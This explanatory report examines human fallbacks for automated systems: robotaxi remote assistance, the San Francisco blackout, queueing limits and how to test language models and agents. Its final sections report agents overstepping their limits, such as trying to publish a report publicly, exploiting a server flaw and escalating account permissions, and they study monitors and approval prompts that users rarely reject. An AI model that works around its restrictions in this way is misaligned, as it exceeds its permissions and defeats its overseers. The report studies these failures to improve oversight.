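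The doctors gained from the model in one trial and hardly at all in the other, and in neither did they clearly do better than the model alone. GPT-4 is also far weaker than current models, so the AI is now more likely to outperform the doctor. A developer can't predict how well a person and a component will do together from their separate scores. The person, the component and the two together all need testing on the same inputs, including inputs on which the component fails.

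### Remote assistance as a job

Companies that run automated vehicles use remote assistance workers as a fallback. To find out how these workers perform, US Senator Edward Markey sent questions about remote assistance to seven companies in February 2026. All seven replied by letter, including Aurora (2026), which makes driverless lorries. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey) sets out his findings, with some figures that the companies supplied later.

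| Company | What assistants may do | One-way delay (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice | Not given |
| May Mobility | Suggest or approve driving choices | 100–140, at worst 500 |
| Motional | Approve the vehicle's plan or suggest another path | 300 to the assistant, 80 back |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | 200 |
| Tesla | Advise, change the path, and as a last resort drive at up to 10 mph (16 km/h) | Not given |
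| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest paths | 150 from the US, 250 from abroad |
| Zoox | Assess the scene or suggest a path | At worst 333 |

Of the seven companies, only Tesla reported letting assistants drive in service. In its letter, Tesla calls this a last resort for moving a car out of a bad position without waiting for someone to reach it. Waymo has a tool that lets specially trained staff prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph, but had never used it outside training.

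Markey's office argues that delays could leave assistants with outdated information. It cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, though it acknowledges that nobody has established a limit for remote assistance. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) compares the company's delays to the blink of an eye. The person takes longer than the connection. According to Waymo's letter, the whole exchange takes "a matter of seconds", including the time for the assistant to look and reply. The companies say their vehicles can stop or pull over safely without an answer. If so, a wrong answer is more dangerous than a slow one, which mostly just delays the vehicle.

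Assistants also deal with collisions. A Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, and stopped in its lane. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reports that an assistant in Novi, Michigan, called emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb.

All seven companies described how they select or train assistants. Motional's training takes about 60 days. Waymo certifies its assistants separately for each type of request and retrains them every six months. About half of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines and hold Philippine driving licences. Markey's office criticises this because these assistants have not passed an American driving test. Waymo answers that it trains them on local road rules and reserves the most complex tasks for staff in the United States. Aurora's assistants work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's work under eight hours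 and take a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes of work.

These facts describe how assistants are prepared, but testing a fallback requires evidence of how well they perform. Several of the companies say they measure this, but none of the letters includes an error rate.

The companies also refused to say how often their vehicles need help. May Mobility wrote that the numbers were not comparable between companies and could mislead. Waymo called them trade secrets and added that the raw count of requests reveals little about its software, which resolves the vast majority of them before an assistant answers. Motional did disclose that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% now, but these shares don't show whether the total rose or fell.

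Waymo's objection has some merit, but the company could meet it by publishing how many answers its cars act on. Without that number, we could not work out how many wrong answers the cars act on, even if we knew the error rate. Waymo's cars drive about 4 million miles a week. If they acted on one answer every 100 miles and one answer in 1,000 was wrong, they would act on 40 wrong answers a week. If they acted on one answer every 10,000 miles, the same error rate would mean about one wrong answer every two and a half weeks.

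### The school bus in Austin

On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children on the other side of the road. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out, so Texas law required approaching drivers to wait. According to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Novi replied "No", and the car drove past the bus with the stop arms still out. Nobody was hurt. Five cars with human drivers also passed the bus illegally, four of them before the assistant replied.

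Markey's office says the case casts doubt on the companies' assurance that their vehicles ignore dangerous advice. It also asks whether a slow connection or the lack of an American licence was to blame. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause, but neither explanation fits well. The assistant worked in Michigan. The bus was stopped long enough for four cars to pass, so a delay of a fraction of a second is unlikely to have kept the assistant from seeing its signals.

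The assurance may hold for some kinds of advice but not others. Waymo says in its letter that its software rejects unsafe path suggestions, and describes a car that delayed following one because a cyclist was about to cross the path. The software can check a suggested path against what the sensors detect, but it has much less to check a "No" answer against, because it presumably sent the question only when it could not answer it from sensor data.

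Before the NTSB published its account, Koopman had argued in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that an assistant who tells a car the colour of a traffic light is doing part of the driving, even without a steering wheel. Waymo says that assistants only advise and the car remains responsible for driving. Whichever description is right, the car's behaviour in Austin depended on how one person interpreted a picture.

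Waymo could adopt an agreement rule, requiring a second assistant to confirm any answer that lets a car pass a possible school bus. Such a rule might have prevented the error. The car was already in a safe state, and waiting longer would have taken a minute or so. Waymo had updated its software for school buses by then, and Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that regulators are now examining whether the update worked.

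### Remedies and the evidence for them

An earlier warning gives people more time for every step. In the studies that Liang and colleagues compared, the recommended warning times were on average 6 seconds longer than the average takeover time. The benefit levels off, though, and drivers may take a very early warning for a false alarm. Drivers also don't use all of the extra time. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers with more time responded 1.35 seconds later. In the few studies that compared types of warning, drivers responded 1.41 seconds faster to a sound or a vibration than to a visual-only warning, which is a reason to question Tesla's removal of the chime from its alert.

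When targets are rare, a plant can insert test cases into the normal work, as airports do by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues (2007), in *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks*, found that most of the remedies they tried did little, but a short burst of practice with frequent targets and immediate feedback reduced misses when targets became rare again. They tested volunteers in a laboratory, so a plant would have to check that the result holds for its own reviewers.

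Inserted cases measure reviewers' performance, so they are worth having even if they don't improve it. Suppose the pipe plant adds 25 old photographs of corroded pipes to each month's referrals, adding 50 minutes of work. After three months, reviewers who find 90% of corrosion will have caught about 67 of the 75, and reviewers who find 70% will have caught about 52. The plant would then know whether its referrals are doing any good. The old photographs need to be as difficult as the real ones, or the result will overstate how well reviewers perform.

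Asking people for their own judgment before they see the machine's answer reduces automation bias. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who had to commit to a provisional answer took no longer over the task, but they were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong. The method therefore suits cases in which the component is often wrong. At the pipe plant, these are the unfamiliar pictures, where the component misses half of the corroded pipes.

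Practice helps too. In the studies that Zhang and colleagues combined, drivers were 1.00 second faster at their second takeover than at their first. Both takeovers usually happened in the same experiment, so the figure doesn't show how long the improvement lasts. To prevent the decline that the Polish clinics may have seen, an owner could have people do some of the work without the component and compare their results from year to year.

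### Reducing harm or moving blame

Many rules require a person to oversee automated decisions. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and it mentions automation bias as a danger overseers should know about. Supporters of such rules expect people to catch errors that would otherwise be missed. For nuclear uses, Adelard considers it most realistic to have a person approve all decisions, or at least the key ones, and adds that oversight also helps investigators after an incident. Some evidence supports human oversight. Drivers step in when their cars lose track of the vehicle ahead, and a person and an automated system together tend to do better than either alone when the person is the stronger of the two.

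Critics reply that the rules often require things people can't do. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight the policies require. In his view, the policies do harm because they make faulty systems look acceptable and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility. Elish (2019) calls the operator in this position a "moral crumple zone", because the operator takes the blame and so protects the company and its technology, much as the front of a car crumples to protect the passengers.

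The death of a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 fits both accounts. An Uber test car hit her while the safety driver was looking at a phone. The NTSB named the driver's inattention as the probable cause, so an attentive person might well have prevented the death. It also found that Uber had supervised its drivers poorly and done too little to prevent the complacency that comes with watching a machine that usually works. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

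The two sides disagree mostly about who has to prove what people can do. Green proposes that before an agency may rely on its form of oversight, it should have to show evidence that the oversight works and submit that evidence to public review. A plant could use its results from inserted photographs as evidence. The seven vehicle companies would have to publish how often their assistants are wrong.

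## Planning for many requests for help at once

Remote assistance can fail as a fallback when 300 cars request help at the same time, even if an assistant may answer one car correctly within seconds. On an ordinary day, requests are unrelated, such as one about a parked van and another about a closed lane. But a power cut, a storm or a software fault can put hundreds of cars in difficulty together. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and testing cases one at a time doesn't reveal it.

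### How a queue builds up

The number of helpers kept busy is the number of requests per minute, λ, multiplied by the minutes each request takes, s:

a = λ × s

With c helpers on duty, the queue grows while a is above c. Waits are already long when a is slightly below c, because requests arrive irregularly and helpers can't save idle time from quiet periods for busy ones.

The Erlang C formula, which dates from the early days of telephone exchanges, gives the chance that a new request has to wait because every helper is busy:

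C = W / (1 + a + a²/2! + … + a^(c−1)/(c−1)! + W), where W = (a^c / c!) × c / (c − a)

The terms in the denominator are the relative weights of having no helper busy, one busy, two busy and so on. W is the total weight of all situations in which every helper is busy, so C is the share of time that every helper is busy. The average wait is C × s / (c − a). With two helpers and a = 1.5, W is 4.5 and C is 4.5 / 7, or 64%.

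For an invented centre with 70 assistants who take an average of one minute per request, the formula gives:

| Requests a minute | Chance of waiting | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 15% | 1 second |
| 65 | 44% | 5 seconds |
| 68 | 74% | 22 seconds |
| 69 | 86% | 52 seconds |
| 70 or more | Rises towards 100% | Grows without limit |

From the first row to the fourth, the work increases by 15% and the average wait grows about sixtyfold. Waits are also longer for small teams with the same workload per person. Seven assistants receiving 6.5 requests a minute would keep cars waiting an average of 95 seconds, compared with 5 seconds for 70 assistants receiving 65. This is a good reason to share assistants among cities, but a blackout in one city then delays answers in the others.

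If requests rise to 80 a minute and the assistants clear 70, the queue grows by 10 a minute. After half an hour, 300 requests are waiting, and the newest will wait over four minutes. If requests then fall to 60 a minute, clearing the queue takes another half hour.

A centre that averages 60 unrelated requests a minute receives about 1,800 in half an hour, and chance typically moves that total by about 42. Unrelated requests would therefore practically never reach 2,400 in half an hour, which is 80 a minute. A manager who sees this can assume that the cars have a problem in common.

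The example assumes a constant 80 requests a minute, but a waiting car sends no new requests. Suppose the requests come from 800 cars, each of which drives for nine minutes between requests. Once the assistants are fully occupied, they release 70 cars a minute, so 630 cars are driving at any time. Another 70 are getting an answer, and the queue levels off at 100 waiting cars. The rate of new requests drops to 70 a minute, which looks like an improvement, but the 100 waiting cars are standing in the road and blocking other traffic.

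Erlang's formula also assumes that requests arrive separately. If 60 a minute arrived as one group of 600 every ten minutes, the last cars in each group would wait about eight minutes, and the average wait would be nearly four minutes instead of one second. In *Beyond Safety Drivers*, Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019) developed a way to staff remote-assistance centres that receive requests in large groups. In their analysis, each group comes from a single car that sends simulated versions of the road ahead to many assistants, and the number of assistants grows in proportion to group size. They note that the mathematics could also apply to disasters.

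### The San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in traffic lanes and junctions. At a California Public Utilities Commission conference in January, a Waymo representative declined to give the number of stalled cars or a timeline, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*. Waymo supplied both in a filing to the commission three weeks later.

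The filing, Waymo (2026), explains that the cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. In some cases, a car first asks a remote assistant to confirm that it can go, and it waits until it gets an answer. The afternoon went as follows:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 PM | Waymo detects the first dark signals, and its cars have few problems with them for several hours |
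| About 3 PM | Waymo begins to recall cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 PM | Requests for confirmation rise far above the usual level, and answers slow down |
| About 5:55 PM | Waymo suspends its ride service and speeds up the parking and recall of cars |
| Next day | Service resumes, except where the power is still out |

Between noon and 11 PM, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of 120 seconds or more that met the commission's definition of being unable to proceed without outside help. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself, and people retrieved the remaining cars. Waymo says that some of the stops resulted from congestion, other drivers' behaviour or routine traffic rather than dark signals. Only 829 cars were in the area, so some reports of the later city hearing were wrong to describe more than 1,500 stalled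 cars.

The cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. Even if all 1,593 stops had been at dark signals, there would have been fewer than one stop for every four crossings. The cars could usually handle the junctions, but delays in confirming the doubtful cases were enough to obstruct the streets.

At least three cars hindered emergency services, according to SFCTA, the county transportation authority. Cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo told the hearing that the surge in requests had also slowed the hotline, so the city's usual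 way to get a stalled car moved failed for the same reason as the cars' own requests for help. The mayor, quoted in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), said he called Waymo's chief executive to get the cars off the road.

In February 2026, Waymo reported about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. The number on duty may have been different on the night of the blackout. If all 829 cars had sent requests at once and each request had taken a minute to answer, 70 assistants with no other work would have needed about 12 minutes.

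### How Waymo and its critics explain it

Waymo blames the scale of the outage, which caused a "concentrated spike" in requests and then a backlog. It says it added the confirmation checks as a precaution when it first deployed the cars, and that they had worked in smaller outages. In its filing, the company argues that the event raises no safety or reliability issue for the commission's new rules to address.

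Koopman told Fortune that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. In his view, Waymo lacked the capacity to help so many cars at once and should have suspended service as soon as they had trouble. He asked what would have happened in an earthquake. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, suggests that the company may also have managed its queue badly. He noticed that some stopped cars were blocking others, so assistants might have had to free particular cars first, which is difficult with a system that treats each car separately. Smith presents this as speculation, but Waymo later told the city that it had created a system for prioritising problems.

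Both sides describe a backlog of requests but disagree about whether Waymo should have expected it. Waymo's account of the confirmation checks supports the critics. The number of requests in a blackout grows with the number of cars, so a rule that worked for a small fleet needed review as the fleet grew. The timing of the suspension supports the critics less clearly. Signals had been dark for five hours before the surge, but the cars had handled them well, so Koopman's advice would have meant suspending service at about 5 PM, roughly an hour earlier than Waymo did.

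### Changes since the blackout

Waymo has added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights. The company can also mark a region as having a blackout. Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, says in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) that cars in such a region no longer need to ask assistants about dark traffic lights.

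This removes the cause of the queue, but it also removes a check on the car's decisions. Whether that makes the cars less safe depends on how often assistants used to tell a car not to go, which Waymo's filing doesn't report. If they almost never did, the check added little, but if they stopped one car in fifty from making a dangerous crossing, the company has to replace that protection.

Waymo told the city it had improved its staffing for major incidents but gave no numbers, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). City supervisor Myrna Melgar called the company's support adequate "for the day-to-day" but not for disasters.

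Later events had other shared causes. On July 4, 2026, heavy traffic after a fireworks display stranded dozens of Waymo cars in San Francisco's Presidio park, and some ran out of battery power (ABC7 News, *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets*, 2026). Marking an area as blacked out would not have helped in that case.

Waymo has more warning of storms than of blackouts. Five days after the blackout, it paused service because of a flash flood warning, according to KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather*. On November 18, 2026, several cars got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Waymo said it had tracked that storm and reduced its fleet before pausing service at about 11 AM, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service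 on Nov. 18, 2026*. Reducing the fleet limits how many cars can get stuck, but the cars still on the road need a way to avoid flooded streets.

### Alarm floods in industrial plants

Control rooms had this problem long before driverless cars. When one piece of equipment fails, the pressures, flows and temperatures around it also leave their normal ranges, and each sets off its own alarm. Engineers call the result an alarm flood. On 24 July 1994, after an electrical storm disturbed the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales, two operators faced 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before an explosion, which left each of them less than five seconds per alarm if they split the alarms evenly.

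Operators might have been able to handle any one of those alarms on its own. *Why is alarm management an issue?*, guidance from HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, therefore sets requirements for the whole alarm system as well as for single alarms. Each alarm should have a defined response, operators should have enough time to carry it out, and the system should allow for human limits.

Plants reduce alarm floods by ranking alarms and suppressing those that follow from another. If a pump stops, the operator needs the alarm about the pump but not ten more about low flow downstream. Marking a blackout region works similarly, because a single decision about the region replaces hundreds of answers about separate junctions. But if one of the low flows has a different cause, such as a leak, suppressing its alarm may keep the operator from finding out.

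### Setting limits and raising the alarm

A company can work out how many helpers it needs for the worst case. If N cars ask at once, each answer takes s minutes and no car may wait longer than w minutes, the number of helpers required is

c = N × s / (w + s)

If 829 cars ask for help at once, each answer takes one minute and no car may wait more than two minutes, 277 helpers are needed. A company with only 70 helpers could handle 210 simultaneous requests, so it should keep no more than 210 cars in any area where one event could stop them all. It could also reduce the number of cars that need to ask. If only a quarter of the 829 did, 70 helpers would be enough.

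The limit can be much looser for cases that can safely wait, such as the pipe photographs. A car in a junction causes harm from the first minute, and the harm grows if an ambulance is behind it.

An alarm based on the number of new requests can stop working once a queue forms, because waiting cars send no more requests. The company should therefore also watch the length of the queue and the longest wait. In the example with 80 requests a minute, the newest car's expected wait passes 30 seconds after three and a half minutes. An alarm at that point leaves time to act if the staff have already agreed what to do, such as accepting no new passengers and parking the cars that can still drive.

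### When nobody can answer

More assistants don't help if the cars can't reach them. On March 31, 2026, at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go driverless taxis stopped in the roads of Wuhan, China, according to a traffic police officer cited by Reuters (2026). Police blamed a "system failure". *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日*, from the Chinese news site ifeng (2026), attributes the stoppage to a lost connection between the cars and Baidu's cloud computers. It reports several rear-end collisions and a passenger stuck on an elevated road for nearly two hours. Baidu had not published the cause by early September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆* (2026), so ifeng's explanation remains unconfirmed.

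If this account is right, the cars' fallback response to a single network fault created a hundred obstructions. ifeng describes a draft Chinese national standard that would require a car to carry out a reasonable manoeuvre by itself when its connection is unstable or remote assistance fails. If the traffic lights are out, this could mean treating the junction as a four-way stop or, if the car can't cross safely, pulling over before it. Smith wants the definition of "minimal risk condition" to include a minimum standard, because the present definition allows a car to stop in a traffic lane where a human driver would not.

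A company can test such plans with an emergency drill. Two months before the blackout, law professor Matthew Wansley and a co-author proposed that regulators require robotaxi companies to take part in simulated emergencies, according to Smart Cities Dive (2025). A company can run a drill without blocking real streets by sending its assistants simulated requests at several times the normal rate, then cutting the connection to some test cars on a closed track. The company should record how long the oldest request waits, when someone decides to suspend service, and where the disconnected cars stop.

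City dispatchers should take part, because the hotline failed along with the rest of the system in San Francisco. Since July 2026, California law has required companies to let first responders reach a person within 30 seconds. Dispatchers can check this with one call on a quiet morning, but they should also make 31 calls while the assistants are overloaded.

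## Language models and agents: guessing, declining and working around obstacles

A language model, which replies to text with text, can receive almost anything a person can type, whereas a pipe camera receives only pictures and a robotaxi only what its sensors pick up on the road. If the plant gives its engineers a language model to answer questions about the maintenance records, they will ask it about pipes, but also about overtime rules, an odd smell in unit 4 and a contractor's letter in Portuguese. The owner can write "maintenance records only" into the ODD, but this limit can't be checked with a simple instrument, as a clock checks the time or a rain gauge the rainfall. A program that checks it has to interpret the text, so it will usually be a learned component too, with errors of its own.

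An agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a browser, a database or a command line, and chooses each step after receiving the result of the last one. Its owners can't list the questions it will get, but they can be much more exact about what it may do. The plant, for example, can list the agent's tools and let it read the inspection schedule but not change it. Limits on an agent's actions therefore have to provide much of the protection that limits on inputs provide for a camera.

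The failure table for a language model needs rows that the camera's table lacks. The model may guess, and an invented measurement reads as smoothly as a real one. It may refuse a harmless request. It may give different answers to the same question, because the software that runs it normally picks each word partly at random from the likely candidates. An agent that meets an obstacle, such as a page it has no permission to open, may look for a way around it instead of stopping.

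### Testing whether a model declines

A model declines when it replies that it can't answer or asks for the missing information. Testers check for this with questions that nobody could properly answer as written. "What was the pipe's wall thickness in 2019?" is unanswerable if nobody measured it that year. "When is the pump due for service?" is underspecified in a plant with thirty pumps. "Why did we replace pipe 2107 in May?" has a false premise if the old pipe is still there.

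The test also needs ordinary questions, because otherwise a model that declines everything would get full marks. Here are invented results for 600 questions:

| | Answers | Declines |
|---|---|---|
| 500 answerable questions | 460 right, 15 wrong | 25, all needlessly |
| 100 unanswerable questions | 70, all guesses | 30 |

Making this model more cautious would probably reduce the 70 guesses and increase the 25 needless refusals, so the owner has to count both.

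In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 leading models on questions from 20 datasets. Besides the kinds above, these included matters of opinion and questions whose answers had gone out of date. Larger models did little better than smaller ones. Further training in step-by-step reasoning, which had brought impressive results on hard problems, made models on average 24% worse at declining to answer, even in mathematics and science. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem is solvable but do not state it in their replies. A monitor that reads a model's internal values might therefore catch some guesses that look sound in the reply.

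Developers have since replaced those models. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent ones on easy questions and sorted the wrong answers by cause. In about 8% of the wrong answers, the model had accepted a false premise or solved the well-known version of a puzzle after the testers had changed a key detail. In only 4%, the model declined to commit to anything definite. When recent models are wrong, then, they still nearly always give an answer. The questions all had correct answers, so the test doesn't measure how often the models decline when they should. People also give answers when they should decline. When the researchers asked about an event that had never happened, three of four people named a real treaty.

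Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives on 39% of the questions they got wrong, Google's on 14% and OpenAI's on 7%. An owner can't yet use such hedging to detect wrong answers, because the researchers did not label right answers for hedging. If a model hedges just as often when it is right, its hedging would produce mostly false alarms.

Needless refusals were less common and came only from Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 5.5 refused in 1.6% of its attempts, although every question was harmless.

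### Why guessing pays

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers' training and grading methods reward guessing. If an exam gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so the best strategy is always to guess. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), MMLU-Pro, GPQA, SWE-bench and other widely cited tests grade this way.

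Such grading can rank the more dangerous of two models higher. Suppose one model answers 100 questions and gets 80 right and 20 wrong. Another declines 25 of them and gets 72 right and 3 wrong. The first model scores 80 points and the second 72, even though the first gives nearly seven times as many wrong answers.

To remove the incentive, the test has to charge for wrong answers. Suppose an owner wants answers only when their chance of being right is above a target t. A right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the chance of being right is p, answering earns on average

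p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is positive only when the probability of being correct, p, is greater than the target, t. With a target of 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so the model that answered everything scores 80 − 60 = 20 and the other model scores 72 − 9 = 63. With a target of 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points. Usual grading applies the same rule with a target of zero. The target corresponds to the limit in Chow's rule, so a plant that refers every case with more than a 1% chance of error uses a target of 99%.

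Kalai and colleagues want to change the scoring of the tests that dominate the leaderboards. They don't think more tests of hallucination will solve the problem. One test that penalizes guessing has little effect when a dozen others reward it. The drop that Kirichenko and colleagues measured after reasoning training fits the argument, because such training commonly rewards only a correct final answer, but it isn't proof, since the training changes other things as well.

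The scoring rule can't correct a model's estimate of its own chances. A model that gives a false answer a 95% chance of being right will still answer at a target of 90%. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) addresses this in training by having the model state a confidence with each answer and basing the reward on both the answer and the accuracy of the stated confidence. Whether a model can gain reward by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and stating 0% confidence depends on the formula. Suppose the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between that number and the confidence. When the stated confidence matches the true chance p of being right, the average reward is p². An answer with a 40% chance of being right then earns 0.16 on average, and a deliberately wrong one earns nothing. A model trained this way may still answer everything, but the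 owner can use its stated confidence to decide on referrals.

### Right once and right every time

Kelly and colleagues, who work at Google, also measured how consistently models answer. Their 544 questions are ones that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four, in which the details change but the task stays the same. Each model answered every question six times. If c of the six answers were right, the chance that four answers picked from the six are all right is

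c(c − 1)(c − 2)(c − 3) / (6 × 5 × 4 × 3)

Five right answers out of six give 120/360, or one in three. Multiplying the results for the four questions in a family gives the chance of 16 right answers out of 16, which the researchers use as their measure of a model's floor. Five of the 18 models show how the figures differ:

| Model | Right on a single try | Right at least once in four tries | Right on all four | Right on all 16 in a family |
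|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 85.4% | 60.9% | 25.6% |

The top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try but averaged 85.8% on the last measure. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 are less than 7 points apart in the first column but 29 points apart in the last.

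A drop of this kind is partly due to arithmetic, since any model that sometimes fails is more likely to fail at least once in 16 tries than in a single try. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors occurred at random, it would get all 16 tries right only 70% of the time. It does much better because its errors recur on the same questions.

The choice of operating method depends partly on whether errors recur. Subtracting the third column of figures from the second gives the share of questions on which four tries would produce a mixture of right and wrong answers. For GPT-6 Luna this is about 25%, so asking four times and comparing the answers would expose many of its errors. For GPT-6.2 Astra it is 0.4%, while all four tries would be wrong on 2.1% of questions, so asking that model again would rarely help.

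Owners are more likely to expose an error by rewording a question without changing the right answer, as in metamorphic testing, than by repeating it word for word. Among the 12 best models, most question families with any error had errors on just one of their four questions.

The percentages don't carry over to everyday use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model on a trial panel had failed. Ordinary requests should produce fewer errors. If an engineer at the plant reads each answer and can ask again, the single-try figure matters more. If the model fills in thousands of similar forms overnight with nobody watching, the floor is the better guide.

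People can do worse than models even on easy questions, so a person is not always the better fallback. Four people each tried one question from every family and were right 90.8% of the time, which is below the best models' single-try scores, even though the researchers had removed the questions that fewer than three of the four people solved. People did best on questions about pictures and worst on arithmetic and logic, while the models did the reverse. Errors in visual perception made up 73% of the models' wrong answers. A plant would therefore gain more by referring a count of valves in a photograph to a person than by referring a scheduling puzzle.

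More computation doesn't close the gap on vision tasks either. When the researchers raised Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high, its floor rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision tasks.

### Working around an obstacle

An agent's error can be an action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case inside the company in which an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. An automated check blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do. A failed upload is an ordinary fault that a failure table could have listed, with "stop and report" as the acceptable behaviour. If developers reward an agent only for finishing tasks, stopping earns it no more than failing, so it has an incentive to try workarounds, just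 as an exam with no penalty for wrong answers encourages guessing.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports similar behaviour on other organisations' systems. Claude models exploited a basic software flaw on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and got around restrictions on data access and on one of their own tools. Anthropic considers the impact minimal and the behaviour significantly less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it reported in July and September. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that the company didn't give the number of incidents or the share of runs in which they occurred, so outsiders can't estimate how common the behaviour is.

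Anthropic responded by switching off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that new monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Excluding the conditions for a failure works well when the failure is silent and fast, as it was here. According to Rijo, most of the cases came to light in a later review of transcripts, so an alarm could not be relied on. A form can do harm as soon as the agent submits it, which leaves no time for a person to step in. Delaying an evaluation hurts no one, and the boundary is easy to enforce because a network connection is either on or off.

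The exclusion has a drawback, because some of the evaluations gave Claude internet access on purpose, to grade it on real-world tasks. Restoring access will depend on the monitoring. Anthropic's new tooling blocked every case in the report but, as with replaying past accidents, this shows only that the monitor handles known workarounds, and an agent may find others.

### Limiting what an agent can do

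An owner can prevent many harmful actions by giving an agent only the permissions its task needs. In another case at Anthropic, a user asked for read-only access to billing data, and the agent tried to grant a role with full control of the account. The automated check caught the mismatch. The company would not have needed the check in this case if the agent had lacked permission to grant that role.

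Narrow permissions take work to maintain, and users also loosen them. A sandbox is an isolated environment where an agent can run commands without affecting anything outside. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of the command-line version of Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, had written rules that let some commands run without a permission prompt. Most of those rules allowed almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

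In a trial run, the agent lists the changes it would make without making them. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to delete duplicate inspection records and expects about a dozen deletions. A list of 4,000 is obviously a mistake, and even if nobody reads the list, a fixed rule can stop any run that would delete more than 50 records. A trial run is much less useful for catching one wrong deletion among twelve right ones. The records may also change before the real run, so the agent should make the approved deletions and not work out a new list.

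An agent cannot harmlessly rehearse some steps, such as sending an email or opening a valve. Preparation can make other steps harmless. If the plant copies the records first, it can undo a wrong deletion, so the agent no longer needs permission for each one. The owner can then require confirmation only for steps that nobody can reverse.

### Whether people check what they approve

Claude Code used to ask users by default before running a command or changing a file, and according to Anthropic's figures, they approved 97% of these requests. A perfect reviewer would have done the same if 97% of the requests were safe, so the rate alone doesn't prove that users were careless. To find out whether users really check the requests, someone has to insert some that a careful person would reject. An industrial plant can test the people who review its inspection photographs in the same way, by inserting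 old photographs of corroded pipes.

In an Anthropic study, 1,053 paid testers, all working professionals, reviewed permission requests in a purpose-built coding environment. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. This is a worse failure than the automation bias measured in radiologists, and the falling rate suggests that the number of requests is part of the cause.

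Developers may be more careful with their own projects than the testers, who had no code of their own at risk. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it was about to replace most of the approval requests with an automated check. But 13.6% is so far from dependable that, even allowing for both points, requiring approval for every command is not an adequate safeguard.

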